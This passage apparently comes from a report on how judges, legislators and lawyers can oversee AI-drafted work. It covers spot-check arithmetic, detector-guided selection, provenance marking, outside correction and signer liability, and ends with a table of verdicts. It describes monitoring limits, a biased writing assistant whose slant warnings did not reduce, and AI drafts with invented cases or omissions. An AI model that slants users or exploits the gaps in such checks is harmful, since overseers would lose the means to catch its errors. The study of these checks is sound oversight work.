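1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If 1 percent of drafts are faulty, checking fifty gives only a 39 percent chance of finding a fault. The next table gives the number of checks needed for a 95 percent chance, assuming that the checker always recognises a fault.

| Share of drafts that are faulty | Checks needed |
|---|---|
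| 25% | 11 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A checker who recognises only 30 percent of faults would need about 1,000 checks instead of 299. Spot checks are therefore a good way to expose a drafter that often fails, but a poor way to confirm that failures are rare. An office that checks five drafts a week would take more than a year to complete even 299 checks, and the developer would probably have replaced the model by then.

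*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposes a different kind of spot check for AI companies. Independent auditors choose a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If those people can't, work on it stops until they can. The equivalent in a legislator's office would be to pick a bill and ask the staff member responsible for it why it defines "State" as it does. This could expose a definition that nobody chose, which a careful reading of the bill might miss.

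### How to spend ten hours

Suppose an office receives 40 AI drafts a week, four of them faulty, and the principal has ten hours to review them. She could skim all 40 for 15 minutes each and catch 30 percent of the faults, or check five for two hours each and catch 90 percent of the faults in those five.

| Method | Faulty drafts she reads | Faults she finds |
|---|---|---|
| Skim all 40 | 4 | 1.2 |
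| Check 5 at random | 0.5 on average | 0.45 |
| Check 5 that include 2 faulty ones | 2 | 1.8 |

Selective checking finds more than skimming only if the five drafts contain more than a third of the four faults (1.2 ÷ 0.9 = 1.33). To achieve that, her selection has to be about 2.7 times as good as chance.

Software might help her choose. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to take claims that two models had both accepted and rank them by how likely they were to be false. It ranked a false claim above a true one 82 percent of the time on familiar material, but only about 65 percent on new material. If a similar tool worked equally well on whole drafts, and its scores followed bell curves of equal width, the five highest-scoring drafts would contain nearly half of the faults on familiar subjects and about a quarter on new ones. Selective checking would therefore do better on familiar subjects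 but worse on new ones. The detector also needs access to the models' internal activity, which few offices have.

Making each check faster might be more practical. If quotations with links and a short search log cut a thorough check from two hours to less than 45 minutes, even random checks would find more faults than skimming.

The count of faults can mislead, though, because skimming catches contradictions and stray text, while a thorough check might catch a missing objection. A principal who cares most about omissions might reasonably prefer finding 0.45 serious faults to finding 1.2 minor ones. She could also skim most drafts and thoroughly check one or two at random to estimate what skimming misses.

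The Los Angeles court spends four minutes reviewing each request for a default judgment, and checks that quick can miss defects. Worledge and colleagues sampled 92 requests and found that the court had granted all of them, including six that it should have refused because of defects. The researchers' assistants took an average of 14 minutes per case. At that pace, reviewing the 30,000 requests that the court may receive in a year would take about 7,000 hours instead of 2,000.

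Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models how much checking is worthwhile. Suppose it takes 5 minutes on average to find a fault that is there and 10 minutes to fix it, while a fault that escapes costs 600 minutes. Checking then pays only if the share of faulty drafts is above

5 ÷ (600 − 10) = 0.85 percent

In the model, a checker who knows the drafter's true error rate lets through errors at a rate of 0.85 percent whenever the drafter's own rate is higher than that. If she gets a better drafter, she checks less, so the work gets faster but no more accurate. Accuracy improves only when the drafter's error rate falls below 0.85 percent, at which point she can stop checking. To be 95 percent sure the rate is that low, she would need 352 clean checks in a row.

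Lijo also tested what happens when the checker trusts the drafter too much, using AI reviewers in place of people. Reviewers who were told that the drafter's error rate was a tenth of its true rate checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than correctly informed reviewers did. They let a wrong figure through in 22.5 percent of briefs, while the correctly informed reviewers let none through. A principal who relies on a developer's published accuracy figures without testing the system on her own work could also check too little and miss errors.

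### Disclosing provenance

If a clerk tells the judge that an intern wrote the section on damages, the judge knows to read it carefully. This works only if the drafter knows where the words came from and is willing to say so. Judge Julien Neals's intern was unwilling to say, and a chatbot can't always trace a sentence to the texts it learned from.

Provenance for AI drafts therefore has to come mostly from the software. JudgeGPT's footnotes link to the passages it retrieved, which a judge can open. Word processors could mark text pasted from a chatbot, although a drafter could avoid the mark by retyping the text. AI-writing detectors are another possibility. When Mehmood and colleagues ran one on judges' opinions, it classified more of the text as AI-generated in opinions written after the judges got the assistant. Detectors are useful for research across thousands of opinions, but their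 results are a poor basis for accusing an individual clerk.

Readers will learn less from a general label such as "written with AI" as more drafts carry it. A principal also can't count on the label to protect her from slant, since warning people about a biased writing assistant did not reduce its influence. Provenance information helps most when it is specific enough to guide a check, such as a note that a definition came from a chatbot and nobody has reviewed it.

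### Correction from outside

Outside scrutiny carries over to AI drafters almost unchanged, because opponents, appeal judges and reporters can find a fault whether a person or an AI wrote the text. But it works only where somebody has a reason to look and the means to object.

In the Los Angeles debt cases, only 6 percent of defendants respond to the lawsuit, so most never point out that a claim is too old or that the creditor lacks proof. Worledge and colleagues expect that debt buyers may use AI to file more suits. An AI drafter could therefore add to the court's work in the cases that get the least outside scrutiny.

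AI might also make outside correction easier, since a losing party can ask a chatbot to look for invented cases in a ruling and then check its answer. But someone has to open the ruling first, and institutions don't always learn from those who do. The Volokh Conspiracy reports that the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts told Senator Chuck Grassley it does not systematically track how judges respond to filings suspected of AI errors. Without such a record, a court may not learn of an error that another court using the same tool has already corrected.

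### Liability for the signer

The threat of sanctions doesn't affect an AI system, but it still gives the lawyer who signs the draft a reason to check it. The 1996 experiment on accountability suggests that people respond to such reasons.

In Lijo's model, the share of faulty drafts that get past the signer falls from 0.85 to 0.42 percent when a penalty raises the loss for each missed fault from 10 hours to 20. This assumes that the signer can find the fault by spending longer on the draft. A signer can find a false citation this way, but not a precedent that the AI never retrieved.

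The penalty also has to be credible. *Washington Post* reporters found nobody who knew of House staff being penalized for breaking the AI rules, and a legislator who introduces a bad bill risks little beyond embarrassment. Liability is therefore a useful control on lawyers' citations but a weak one on most of what legislators sign.

### Verdicts on each practice

| Practice | Does it work with an AI drafter? | Basis |
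|---|---|---|
| Choosing a like-minded drafter | Needs changing: test the system on decided cases, and again after each update | Evidence that models differ from judges; argument for the test |
| Deciding the outcome and main reasons first | Holds | Evidence from shoppers; argument for judges |
| Written instructions and limits | Holds best when software enforces the limits and users have training | Evidence on training; argument on enforcement |
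| Asking for a rival draft | Holds and costs much less, but has to be routine | Evidence from AI critics; anecdote from counter-clerks |
| A second reader | Needs changing: use a strong checker and allow for shared errors | Evidence |
| Checking every citation at its source | Holds for false statements, fails for omissions | Evidence |
| Reading the working record | Can work better than with people | One detailed case; otherwise argument |
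| Random spot checks | Holds for measuring error rates, fails as a deterrent to the system | Arithmetic; argument on deterrence |
| Disclosing provenance | Needs changing: software has to record it | Argument |
| Correction by opponents, appeals or the press | Holds where someone has the motive and means to object | Evidence |
| Personal liability of the signer | Holds for the signer, fails for the system | Evidence on accountability; argument on omissions |
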